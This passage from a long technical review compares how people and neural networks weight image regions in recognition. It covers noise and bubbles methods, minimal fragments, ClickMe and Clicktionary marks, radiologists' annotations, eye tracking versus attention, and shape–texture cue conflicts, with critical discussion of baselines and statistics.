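A network can complete far more trials than a person can. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) reports classification images from about ten million trials with networks that recognize handwritten digits. Murray and Gold's participants did at most 1,500 trials in an hour, so one participant would need more than 6,600 hours to do ten million trials.

Better-chosen noise reduces the number of noisy inputs needed. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* needed only 9,800 to 20,000 per classifier, because it varied the noise along the main dimensions of the recordings instead of at every point. Noise and bubbles have also produced readable maps for a convolutional network that recognizes digits and for simpler classifiers of sounds and sleep stages. They can show both which parts of the input carry the most weight in a classifier's decision and what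 the classifier treats as typical of each category.

*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior in understandable functional features* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) varied the shape of faces instead of their pixels. A graphics program generated random three-dimensional faces, and 14 people compared them from memory with the faces of four colleagues. On each of 1,800 trials per colleague, a participant picked the one of six faces that looked most like the colleague and rated the similarity on a six-point scale. The researchers could then reconstruct the face that the participant seemed to have in mind by relating the ratings to each shape parameter.

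They then trained five networks with the same basic architecture on about three million generated images, but for different tasks. Three learned to tell people apart, and one of these also learned to recognize other properties such as age and sex. The fourth was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The fifth, a view-invariant autoencoder, reconstructed the front view of a face shown at any angle. For each participant, Daube and colleagues fitted linear models that predicted the participant's ratings from each network's most compressed layer. They used the predicted ratings to reconstruct a face for each network as well.

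The two autoencoders predicted people's ratings best, about as well as the true shape parameters did. The view-invariant autoencoder's reconstructed faces also had the smallest error relative to people's. But a simple statistical summary of the raw pixels, with no deep network, predicted the ratings almost as well as the autoencoders.

A test on new kinds of faces separated the models. Daube et al. turned the colleagues' faces 30 degrees to either side, aged them to 80 or changed their sex, and asked 12 other people to identify them. The pixel summary did badly on the turned faces but matched people best on the aged ones. In all the other conditions, the view-invariant autoencoder came closest to people among the models that worked from images. The results from the original faces alone could easily have suggested that people compare pixels.

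These results concern the features available in a network, since the linear models' weights on those features were fitted to people's ratings. Attempts to predict the ratings without such fitting failed. People's ratings also differed so much that the models predicted a participant's ratings better than other participants' ratings did. Participants apparently remembered the colleagues differently, and a noise ceiling based on agreement among people would have been too low.

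### Using a network's map to mask pictures for people

Bubbles experiments on people remain slow. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) needed about 36,000 trials to map 40 photographs. As a faster alternative, they propose computing an attribution map from a network, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels, and testing whether people can recognize what is left. Fel and colleagues' timed animal-detection test used similar partly revealed images.

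Muzellec and colleagues showed participants each image for a tenth of a second and then had them choose between two objects. They measured accuracy and whether the photographs that were hard when masked were also hard when intact. The second measure matters because accuracy can stay high even when a mask changes the task. When only the object was visible, people were 93 percent correct, but their accuracy on individual photographs correlated at only 0.38 with their accuracy on the intact versions. With a bubbles mask, accuracy was lower, at 83 percent, but the correlation was higher, at 0.56.

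The researchers made the new masks with SmoothGrad and ConvNeXt, the network whose accuracy across images best matched people's. The 56 participants were 84 percent correct with only 5 percent of the pixels visible. Across mask sizes, they were more accurate with the new masks than with bubbles masks (p = 0.016). Results with the new masks also matched the difficulty of the intact photographs more closely, but this difference was less certain (p = 0.07). With 10 percent of the pixels visible, the correlation with that difficulty was 0.40, hardly better than for the object alone.

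ConvNeXt's accuracy pattern on the masked images matched people's on the intact photographs about as well as the bubbles data did. The paper also reports that these masks worked better than masks from deconvolution, an older attribution method, with p = 0.009. But the reported t-value, 1.888 with 5 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.06.

The strongest result is that people can recognize an object from a small set of pixels chosen by a network. It is harder to tell whether they rely on those pixels when they see the whole photograph because, as with bubbles, people can only use the parts they are shown. If the network's map keeps the ears and hides the muzzle, people will use the ears, even if they would normally rely on the muzzle.

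### The smallest recognizable fragment

Researchers can also crop a picture until recognition fails. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, started with ten pictures and repeatedly reduced them in small steps. At each step they made five new versions of a fragment, four by cropping it toward a corner and one by lowering its resolution. A fragment counted as minimal if most people could recognize it but not any of its five reduced versions. Each participant saw only one fragment of each picture, because someone who has seen a whole horse will recognize its leg. The experiment therefore needed about 14,000 participants, recruited online.

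A tiny change to a minimal fragment could make the object unrecognizable to most people. On average, people's recognition rate fell by 0.71 between a minimal fragment and its reduced version, while the rate for computer models, including deep networks, fell by 0.14. Ullman and colleagues took this as evidence that people use features and a way of combining them that the models lacked.

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks also have many sharp drops in recognition. A network could classify one crop correctly and fail on another that differed by a single row or column of pixels. These drops were more common in networks than in people and occurred at different crops, which were often larger than people's minimal fragments.

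The way Ullman and colleagues chose their fragments explains how both results can be true. Suppose people recognize a fragment of a dog's muzzle only while the nostril is visible. The search will stop just before the nostril is cropped out and people's accuracy collapses. A network that relies on the whiskers need not fail at the same crop. Its accuracy collapses when the whiskers are cropped out, which a test built around people's fragments would miss.

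In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the search with BagNet-33 as the observer. This network adds up evidence from patches 33 pixels wide. Its recognition dropped about as sharply on fragments chosen for it as people's had on fragments chosen for them. The small drop in the original comparison therefore did not prove that networks lack a human-like sensitivity to missing details.

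People and networks can show a similar drop in recognition without using the same details. A search that stops at the last recognizable fragment tends to find a steep drop for any observer that relies on a few crucial features. It would be more informative to compare where these fragments lie in the same photographs and which detail disappears when recognition fails.

Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Machine Minds*, progressively cropped first-person videos of kitchen activities. People's recognition dropped sharply beyond a certain point, while the video networks' confidence fell gradually and sometimes even rose. As with the still images, a fair comparison also needs clips cropped until the networks fail.

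## Regions that people mark as important

A bubbles map of a single photograph takes hundreds of trials. Asking people to mark the parts that help them recognize the object is much faster. The largest collections of such marks come from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. When researchers compared the marks with networks' importance maps, they found that, beyond a certain level of accuracy, more accurate networks have maps that match people's marks less well.

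### The two games

In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) introduced Clicktionary, a game for two people. The "teacher" sees a photograph and paints over parts of it with the mouse. The "student" sees only the painted parts, on an otherwise blank canvas, and types guesses until one is right. Once the teacher starts painting, small square patches keep appearing under the cursor, each close to the last, until the student recognizes the object. This stops teachers from scattering dots or pausing to send hints. Pairs score better if they need fewer patches, and they swap roles after every picture. The importance map of a photograph is the average number of patches that the pairs placed on each pixel.

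Forty-six people played with one set of 100 ImageNet photographs and 14 people with another. Linsley and colleagues split the players into random halves and averaged the maps in each half. The two average maps correlated at 0.88 for the first set and 0.79 for the second. Averaging explains part of this agreement. By the formula given earlier, two groups of 11 or 12 pairs would reach 0.88 if the maps of single pairs correlated at only about 0.4. Pairs that needed fewer patches agreed with each other more and concentrated their marks in smaller areas, so the average map mixes the choices of better and worse players.

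Pairing players was too difficult on a large scale, so *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the student with a network. In its game, ClickMe, the player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints the most informative parts. The network, VGG16, receives patches of about twice the area the player painted. A round ends when the right category is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds, and faster rounds earn more points.

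Over eight months in 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of the important regions in 196,499 ImageNet photographs, or about 2.4 maps per photograph. On animals they nearly always marked the face, even on snakes. On vehicles they favored the front and parts such as wheels and cockpits. Two players' blurred maps of the same photograph correlated at 0.58 on average. Maps of two different photographs still correlated at 0.18, probably because most objects are near the center.

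Linsley and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that ClickMe players learned to mark what helps VGG16 instead of what helps people. Players did not know how the game showed their patches to the network. The average player saw 380 photographs from 1,000 categories, too few to learn what works for each category. The network recognized 53.6 percent of the photographs that the 200 most active players painted, both in the first half of their rounds and in the second. On ten pictures that appeared in both games, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps correlated at 0.59, about as well as the maps from two separate Clicktionary experiments (0.55).

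### Comparing 84 networks with people's marks

Fel and colleagues used these marks for the first large comparison of people and networks. Their 84 networks included convolutional networks, ten vision transformers and 13 networks trained to withstand noise or adversarial changes. For each network, they computed plain gradient maps of photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They chose this method because it works on every network and has no settings. They then correlated each map with the average ClickMe map of the same photograph and divided the result by the ceiling of 0.66.

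DenseNet121, a convolutional network, came closest to people, at 38 percent of the ceiling, or a correlation of only about 0.25 before dividing by the ceiling. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match became worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate, labeled 85.8 percent of the ImageNet photographs correctly but reached only 22 percent of the ceiling. BagNet-33 also reached 22 percent, with an accuracy of just 63 percent, so less accurate networks did not always match people better. Only half the networks did better than the average human map.

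The trade-off between accuracy and alignment remained when Fel and colleagues shrank the gradient maps by a factor of 4 or 16. Shrinking smooths out fine detail, which could otherwise lower the correlations because gradient maps are much grainier than marks painted with a mouse. The trade-off also appeared with 200 photographs from Clicktionary, a game in which both players were people, so ClickMe's network partner cannot be the cause. Networks that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.77).

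### Detecting animals in partly revealed photographs

The timed animal-detection test introduced earlier measures how much of the important regions an observer needs to see. Fel and colleagues recruited 199 people online and showed them gray versions of the Clicktionary photographs. Each revealed area started at the pixel that players had marked most often and grew outward, favoring other heavily marked pixels. The rest was a scrambled version of the photograph, with similar amounts of coarse and fine detail but no recognizable shapes. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and people had another 150 milliseconds to press a key. Nobody saw the same photograph twice.

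The researchers also tested the networks, counting an answer as "animal" if the most probable of the network's 1,000 categories was an animal. They measured the accuracy of people and networks relative to their respective accuracy on intact photographs, since people under time pressure also make mistakes on those.

BagNet-33 matched people most closely, and more accurate networks again tended to match them less. Across networks, the test's scores correlated at 0.51 with the ClickMe map scores and at 0.21 with the Clicktionary map scores. The second correlation was not statistically significant, even though the revealed areas came from Clicktionary. The scrambled background also makes the comparison harder to interpret. People can treat it as noise, but a network trained on ordinary photographs was probably never trained on anything like it. If a network needs more of a dog revealed than people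 do, the background may be interfering with its recognition.

Linsley and colleagues had run a similar test of whether the regions people mark are useful for recognition. They showed 60 people the regions that players had marked, and another 60 people regions from SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse movements to record where people look when they have no particular task. The first group reached its best accuracy when only 6 percent of the image was visible, while the second did so only when the whole image was visible.

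The marked regions are therefore enough for people to recognize an object quickly. In the experiment by Muzellec and colleagues, people could also recognize objects from the few pixels that a ConvNeXt network ranked highest, even though this type of network's maps matched people's marks poorly. The tasks were different, but the result suggests that a photograph can contain several sets of pixels that are each enough for recognition. Two observers with very different maps could each be using one of these sets.

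### Do people know which regions they use?

People mark the regions they believe are important, but those beliefs may be wrong. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested whether the parts people choose are the most useful to other people. They divided 300 ImageNet photographs into 50 segments each. Five online workers per photograph clicked the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important.

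The researchers also used SHAP to rank the segments for three networks. SHAP estimates how much each segment adds to a network's output, averaged over different combinations of the other segments. New workers then saw the segments one at a time, in an order from either people or one of the networks, and tried to name the object.

| Source of the order | Share of its top five segments that people had also chosen (easy photographs) | Photographs recognized within five segments |
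|---|---|---|
| People | | 33 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.87 | 62 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.89 | 21 |
| VGG19 | 0.43 | 16 |

Workers recognized nearly twice as many photographs within five segments when the segments followed Inception-ResNet-V2's order as when they followed people's order. Inception-V3 agreed with people's choices slightly more than Inception-ResNet-V2 did, but its order was less useful than people's order. Overlap with people's marks was therefore a poor guide to how useful a segment was.

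For a photograph of women in kimonos, people marked the garment, while the networks also highlighted the women's faces and hands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may use more context than they mark. If they do, a network that highlights the background may be more similar to people than its score indicates.

Like bubbles, the guessing game has the weakness that people name an object from isolated pieces instead of recognizing it in a whole photograph. A face and a hand might be a good first clue that the object is something people wear, but they add little when the kimono is visible. So the experiment shows that people are not always good at choosing clues for others, but it does not establish which segments they themselves use to recognize an object.

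In this study, the two networks that were more accurate than VGG19 were also closer to people, whereas Fel and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people. But three networks are too few to establish a trend, and all three were less accurate than ConvNeXt.

### A different peak in 2025

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, repeated the ClickMe comparison with hundreds of networks from a public library that covers ten years of computer vision. Alignment again rose with accuracy at first and then fell. The peak was a Wide ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which captured about 50 percent of the variance in the human maps. This figure is comparable to DenseNet121's 38 percent if it is also a correlation divided by the ceiling, which the ClickMe paper describes with a similar phrase. The training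 data and training method helped predict how well a network matched people only among networks less accurate than the Wide ResNet-50.

Adversarial training alone cannot explain why DenseNet121 was not at the top again, because the 2022 comparison included adversarially trained networks and none of them beat it. The later comparison also had a much larger pool of networks and used smoothed gradients instead of plain ones. Smoothing seems the less likely explanation, because it removes noise and so should help ordinary networks like DenseNet121 more than adversarially trained ones, whose gradients tend to be less noisy already. The larger pool may have contained a network that matched people unusually well. Computing both kinds of gradient for DenseNet121 and the new top network would show which change mattered.

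The network that set the new peak may use more human-like cues, or its gradient may only look more human. If Srinivas and colleagues are right, robust training can make gradients look more human without changing which cues a network uses, so the peak may partly reflect that change in gradients. One could check by deleting pixels in order of their importance on the human maps. If the adversarially trained network depends on the marked regions more than other networks do, its accuracy should fall faster than theirs.

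A 2026 experiment has a similar ambiguity, and in this case the mathematics shows its source. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the same architecture on different mixtures of two tasks: classifying photographs and learning which images are probable, meaning that they look like the training photographs. The best match with ClickMe came from a weight of 0.7 on classification and 0.3 on the other task. Networks that learned only one task did worse.

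Both tasks use the same logits. With $F_c(x)$ as the logit of class $c$, the probability that the network assigns to an image is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_c e^{F_c(x)}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all images add up to 1. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the change that Srinivas and Fleuret had warned about, multiplies the sum by $e^{g(x)}$ and so changes which images the network treats as probable. The second task therefore trains the very part of the gradient that has no effect on classification. A network could get a much better ClickMe score from this task and still classify every photograph exactly as before.

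The mixed networks also made more human-like mistakes on distorted photographs than the network that only learned to classify. A change in $g(x)$ cannot affect mistakes, so the second task must also have influenced how the networks classify images. It remains unclear how much of the improvement on ClickMe comes from this influence and how much comes from the change in $g(x)$.

Chang Ortega and colleagues built these networks for the experiment and trained two for each mixture. Their results provide little evidence about how well the large vision-language models of 2026 would match people's marks. The 2025 comparison does not settle this either, because EVA-02, one of its most accurate networks, dates from 2023.

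### One map for each network

All these comparisons use a single kind of map for each network, although the choice of method can change the result substantially. Linsley and colleagues made several maps of VGG16 for the Clicktionary photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, produced maps that correlated with people's at 0.33. Maps from a sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changes in the image, correlated at 0.03. Class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, reached 0.10 on one set of photographs and 0.06 on the other, even though the researchers had picked the version that matched people best.

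The transformers in the 2022 comparison raise the same problem. Fel and colleagues also computed an attention rollout for a standard vision transformer, and it correlated with the ClickMe maps at 0.39. None of the 84 gradient maps scored that high, and this transformer's gradient map reached only 29 percent of the ceiling. But rollout ignores the class, so its maps can match people's marks without showing what the network used to choose its answer. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that rollout is the better method.

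Part of the decline could come from gradient maps that describe newer networks less well, since attribution methods work better on some architectures than on others and many recent networks are transformers. The trade-off would remain if a method lowered every network's score by the same amount.

Two other results make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. The animal-detection test showed a similar trade-off using only the networks' answers, without attribution maps. Linsley, Feng and Serre also describe a comparison with recordings from neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. Networks predicted the activity of these neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent, then worse as it rose further. Neither result shows which regions a network uses, but both suggest that the most accurate networks have become less like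 human and monkey vision in ways that do not depend on how gradient maps are drawn.

### Radiologists' annotations

Doctors might trust a network more if its importance map highlighted the same part of an X-ray that they would. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods did worse than the radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays.

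Saporta and colleagues found that the gap for Grad-CAM was largest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could explain part of this, even if the network responds to the right spot. Grad-CAM also located conditions better when the network was more confident. Some of the poor maps may therefore come from X-rays on which the network had not detected the condition, and a better attribution method would not help with those.

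More recently, Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) report much better agreement in *Is our attention misplaced?* They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to detect disease in chest X-rays and mammograms. They then turned each network's importance map into a mask that labels every pixel as important or unimportant, and compared it with the regions radiologists had marked. For chest X-rays, agreement was 88 percent for the ResNet-50 and 95 percent for the transformer. For mammograms, it was 95 and 97 percent.

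These percentages are high largely because the study counts two masks as agreeing on a pixel when both label it unimportant, as well as when both label it important, and most of an X-ray is unimportant. Suppose a radiologist marks 5 percent of the pixels. The table compares three invented network masks with this annotation. The last column uses the same correction for chance as error consistency, applied to pixels instead of answers.

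| Network's mask | Pixels that agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 95% | 0.00 |
| Marks 5% of the pixels, all in the wrong place | 90% | −0.05 |
| Marks 5% of the pixels, half of them in the right place | 95% | 0.47 |

An empty mask gets the same score as one that covers half of the marked region, and a mask that is entirely wrong still scores 90 percent. On a healthy patient's X-ray, where there is nothing to mark, the empty mask would score 100 percent. Without a correction for chance, or at least the score of an empty mask for comparison, the scores cannot show whether the networks in this study depended on the regions that the radiologists marked.

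The difference between the two networks is hard to interpret as well. Zhu and colleagues used occlusion for the ResNet-50 and attention rollout for the transformer, so the difference could come from the methods. It could also come from training, since the ResNet-50 kept the features it had learned from ImageNet, while the transformer was first trained to fill in missing parts of medical images. Comparing the architectures themselves would require training both networks the same way and using the same attribution method, such as RISE, for both.

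ClickMe players mark what they think helps to recognize an object, while radiologists mark where the disease is. A radiologist may have found the disease by comparing the left lung with the right, which the annotation would not show. So even if the regions important to a network matched the annotations perfectly, the network might not be using the same information as the radiologists.

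## Where people look and where networks attend

Marked regions show only what people believe they use. Eye tracking records where people look during a task, without asking them what matters. Vision is sharp only in the fovea, a small central area of the retina, so people move their eyes several times a second to see different parts of a picture clearly. The pauses between these movements, when the eyes rest on one spot, are called fixations.

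### From fixations to a heatmap

An eye tracker produces a list of fixations, each with a position and a duration. To turn the list into an importance map, researchers draw a soft-edged blob around each fixation, weight it by how long the fixation lasted and add up the blobs. If a person looks at points $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for durations $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the value of the heatmap at point $x$ is

$$H(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k\, e^{-\lVert x-p_k\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

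where $\sigma$ sets the width of the blobs. Researchers often choose a width close to the area that the fovea sees sharply. They can compare the heatmap with a network's map in several ways, such as correlating the two across the whole image, measuring the overlap between their highest-ranked areas, or checking whether their peaks fall in the same place.

The center-only map is an especially important baseline here. People tend to look at the middle of a picture even when nothing interesting is there, so any network map that is brightest in the middle will match their gaze to some extent.

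### Attention weights and attribution maps

Some studies compare gaze with attribution maps, which researchers compute after the network has given its answer. Others use attention weights, which are part of the network's own calculation. An attention layer gives each patch $i$ of the image a weight $a_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum

$$\sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a list of numbers that describes the patch. Changing the weights can change the answer, whereas the network never uses its attribution map.

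Even so, a large attention weight does not make a patch important. Suppose a layer gives a patch of lawn a weight of 0.8 and a dog's muzzle 0.2, but the numbers describing the lawn are all zero. The weighted sum then contains information only about the muzzle, although the attention map is brightest on the lawn. In later layers, the numbers for the lawn may include information from other patches, so a large weight on the lawn could pass on information about the dog. A transformer also has many attention heads, each with its own weights, so researchers have to choose one head or average the weights across heads.

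### Comparisons from 2016 to 2021

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) made an early comparison in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, using the attention weights of networks that answer questions about images. They collected the human maps with a mouse instead of an eye tracker. People saw a blurred picture, a question and its answer, and sharpened as few regions as possible so that someone else could answer. New participants answered 78.7 percent of questions correctly from these partly sharpened pictures and 80 percent from the originals, so the sharpened regions contained nearly everything they needed.

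Maps from two people correlated at 0.62, while the networks' maps correlated with people's at only about 0.25. Two methods that ignore the question matched people's maps better than the networks did. A model that predicts where people look when they have no task reached 0.50, and a map that highlights the center of the image reached 0.46.

To control for center bias, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the center map. The best network's correlation with the remaining maps was 0.11, and the gaze-prediction model's was −0.06. But this keeps only maps that avoid the center, so a model that favors the center was bound to do badly. A fairer control would keep all the maps and statistically remove the center's contribution.

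Van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tracked the eyes of 45 people who viewed 420 photographs. They compared people's earliest fixations on each photograph with the peak of a Grad-CAM map for each of two networks, ResNet18 and vNet. The units in vNet respond to increasingly large areas, as in the human visual system. Grad-CAM's peaks lie on a coarse grid, 7 by 7 for ResNet18 and 4 by 4 for vNet, so the researchers divided each photograph into 16 blocks and checked whether the fixation and the peak fell in the same one. The two fell in the same block in 17.1 percent of photographs for vNet and 11.7 percent for ResNet18, compared with 6.25 percent by chance.

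Van Dyck and colleagues concluded that vNet's spatial priorities were more human-like, but a general preference for the center could explain vNet's advantage. Almost all the average human fixations fell in the four central blocks, as did most of vNet's peaks. Choosing one of those four blocks at random would match people in nearly 25 percent of photographs.

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared networks' attribution maps with six human measures, using only 25 images. Three of the measures were fixations from different viewing tasks. For the other three, people rated how recognizable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved slightly, and reproduced a dot's position from memory. The attribution maps overlapped significantly with the human measures. Guided backpropagation on relatively simple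 networks best predicted what the six measures had in common.

This method's maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, so part of the match may come from edges and fine detail, which also attract people's eyes. Langlois and colleagues also used the maps to mask images. People found images masked with the networks' maps easier to classify than images with control masks, and masks made from the human maps affected how well the networks recognized images. The maps therefore mark useful regions, but an edge detector might find many of the same ones.

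### How the human task and the image change the result

In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) kept the network and the attribution method fixed and varied the human task. Twenty-five people sorted 60 photographs into six categories three times. First, they chose a category while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Then they deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their choice, and finally they outlined the relevant area with a mouse. The researchers compared the 5 percent of each image that people favored most with the top 5 percent of a ResNet-152's Grad-CAM map. The table shows the share of this area that overlapped.

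| Human task | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking while categorizing | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Looking at relevant areas on purpose | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Outlining the relevant area | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Two unrelated maps would overlap by 0.05 on average. The same network's map can appear to match people's over half the area or almost none of it, depending on the task and the image.

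The results also depend on how the maps are compared. When Müller and colleagues correlated the whole maps instead of scoring their overlap, the correlation with Grad-CAM was 0.52 to 0.55 for the outlines and 0.24 to 0.33 for gaze, with no significant difference between the three kinds of image. The overlap score depends only on where each map is strongest, while the correlation also depends on how importance is spread over the rest of the image.

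The outlines matched the network best overall, but that does not make them a better measure of what people use, because choosing a human task for its high similarity to the network would be circular. Each task also had its own problems. People's eyes were drawn to boats near a lighthouse and to anyone sitting in an office. When outlining a desert, some people selected all the sand and others a small patch. For landscapes, the outlines and the gaze from the first task shared only 0.17 of their top areas, so no network could match both closely.

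### Two encoders and two decoders

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of a captioning network makes its attention resemble human gaze. The encoder turns the image into a grid of 196 patches, each described by a list of numbers. The decoder writes the caption one word at a time and assigns new attention weights to the patches for each word.

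The researchers built four networks by pairing each of two encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with each of two decoders, an LSTM and a transformer. The LSTM carries a running summary of the caption from word to word, while the transformer can refer back to every earlier word. All four networks started from encoders pretrained on ImageNet and were trained on the same captions with the same settings.

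Forty-nine students viewed 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In the "describe" task, 22 students described the scene. In the "social" task, the other 27 chose a person and said what that person was paying attention to. The networks wrote captions for the same tasks, and the researchers averaged each network's attention weights over the words of its caption. For each transformer decoder, they used the one of its 32 heads that best matched people's gaze, and checked that choice on images they hadn't used to make it.

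They then calculated the rank correlation between each network's map and each participant's heatmap. The noise ceiling was the average correlation between pairs of participants' heatmaps. The table also gives the number of patches over which attention was effectively spread, and the correlation between the maps for the two tasks.

| Encoder and decoder | Social task, % of ceiling | Describe task, % of ceiling | Patches attended | Correlation between tasks |
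|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LSTM | 89 | 89 | about 195 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, LSTM | 81 | 83 | about 195 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional, transformer | 74 | 60 | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| Transformer, transformer | 57 | 47 | 121–148 | 0.35 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 18–26 | 0.66 |

The choice of decoder explained 43 percent of the variance in alignment, and the choice of encoder explained 9 percent. The decoders also differed in size and depth, so the LSTM's design may not be the only reason for its advantage.

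The networks that best matched where people looked spread their attention almost evenly over the image. A nearly flat map can still score well because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches, not on how much their weights differ. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may also have an advantage because they cover the fixations people make while exploring a new image, before they know what to say about it.

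The LSTM networks' maps also changed much less between tasks than the transformer decoders' maps, which changed far more than people's gaze. The LSTM maps appear to have changed less than people's gaze, but noise in the human data could account for this. Different people did the two tasks, and even an average over 22 or 27 people contains some individual quirks, which lower the correlation between the tasks. Applying the averaging formula given earlier to the reported ceilings gives a noise-free human correlation of roughly 0.74, almost the same as for the convolutional network with an LSTM.

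Even at 89 percent of the ceiling, the best network's map matched one person's heatmap only weakly, because the ceiling was a correlation of just 0.27 in the social task and 0.25 in the describe task. The network's correlations were 0.24 and 0.22, so its map explained about 5 or 6 percent of the variance in the heatmap's ranks.

Comparing each person's heatmap with the average of all the others would raise the ceiling to about 0.50 in the social task and 0.47 in the describe task, if individual quirks are independent. The best network would then reach just under 50 percent of the ceiling in both tasks.

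Some simple maps did better than the trained networks. For each photograph, the average of people's heatmaps for the other 199 reached 94 percent of the ceiling in the describe task. A map that marked only the people in the photograph reached 98 percent in the social task. When the researchers statistically removed the center's contribution, the convolutional network with an LSTM fell from 89 percent in both tasks to 68 percent in the social task and 54 percent in the describe task. Its attention therefore matched gaze in ways specific to each image, but less closely than the original scores suggest. Molmo 7B-D, a much larger vision-language model, kept 78 and 89 percent after the same correction.

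Christian and colleagues also used the attention maps to predict brain activity in eight other people who viewed about 1,000 images. Maps from the convolutional encoder predicted this activity better than maps from the transformer encoder, while the choice of decoder made no overall difference. The maps predicted activity least well in the parietal cortex, an area that helps direct attention, where the researchers had expected them to do best. But these eight people kept their eyes on the center of each image during a memory task, so they were not choosing where to look for the purpose of writing a caption.

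### Vision transformers trained without labels

Training can also affect how closely attention resembles gaze. In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) trained 36 vision transformers on ImageNet photographs. Half learned to predict the labels, and the rest learned without labels through DINO, a method in which a network learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph.

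The researchers showed the networks video clips that people had watched in earlier eye-tracking studies. Throughout the clips, they measured the distance between the point where each head's attention peaked and the point where people looked. On one set of clips from films and television, the best heads of the 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to the typical human gaze pattern as individual adults without autism were. The networks trained with labels were much further away.

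Heads in the later layers of the DINO networks fell into three groups. About 20 percent focused on points such as the main character's eyes and resembled human gaze. Another 60 percent covered whole figures, and the remaining 20 percent mostly covered the background.

A 12-layer network of this kind has 72 heads, and the comparison with people used the five that matched best. Networks trained with labels had as many heads, so this selection does not explain why they did worse. But a few human-like heads do not make the whole network human-like, and the comparison of gaze positions does not show how much the network's output depends on those heads. Switching off those heads, and comparing the effect with switching off the same number of other heads, would help to show this.

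### What gaze leaves out

People can use parts of an image without looking directly at them. In the *HumanVQA* experiment, people answered most questions correctly after a glimpse too short for them to move their eyes. A heatmap of that glimpse would show one blob where they were already looking, even if they had used information from the whole picture. Likewise, when Müller and colleagues made heatmaps from only the first fixation on each image, the overlap with Grad-CAM was 0.26, compared with 0.24 for all fixations.

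People also look at things they do not use. Faces attract their gaze even when the faces are irrelevant, and someone looking for a laptop may check an empty desk. In an experiment without a time limit, people may keep looking around after recognizing the scene, while they remember which key to press.

A dark area in a gaze heatmap is one that people saw only with their less sharp peripheral vision, whereas a dark area in a Grad-CAM map is one that the network processed as thoroughly as the rest but that did not count in favor of the class. A person and a network could therefore use the same cue and still have different maps, if the person saw the cue only in peripheral vision. They could also have similar maps because both favor faces, even when the faces do not affect the person's answer.

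Researchers have to alter the parts of an image that people look at to find out whether people use them. They could blur the most-fixated regions of a photograph for one group of new participants, blur equally large regions elsewhere for another group, and compare how often each group still recognizes the scene.

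## Images whose shape and texture disagree

Blurring a region removes all its cues at once, such as a cat's outline and fur. A cue-conflict image separates the cues by making them point to different categories. If a picture combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, the answer "cat" or "elephant" shows whether a person or network relied more on shape or texture.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

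Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used this design to compare people with four convolutional networks. They made 1,280 images from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. The texture pictures typically showed skin or fur or, for man-made objects, many copies of the object side by side. Both sets covered the same 16 categories, and all four networks had classified every original picture correctly.

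The researchers combined the pictures by style transfer, which uses a trained network to describe shape and texture separately. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of feature map $i$ at position $k$. The responses themselves record where each pattern occurs, so they preserve the cat's shape. The texture comes from the Gram matrix,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

which records how strongly patterns $i$ and $j$ occur together. Adding up over all positions discards where they occur. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses resemble those for the cat and its Gram matrices resemble those for the elephant skin.

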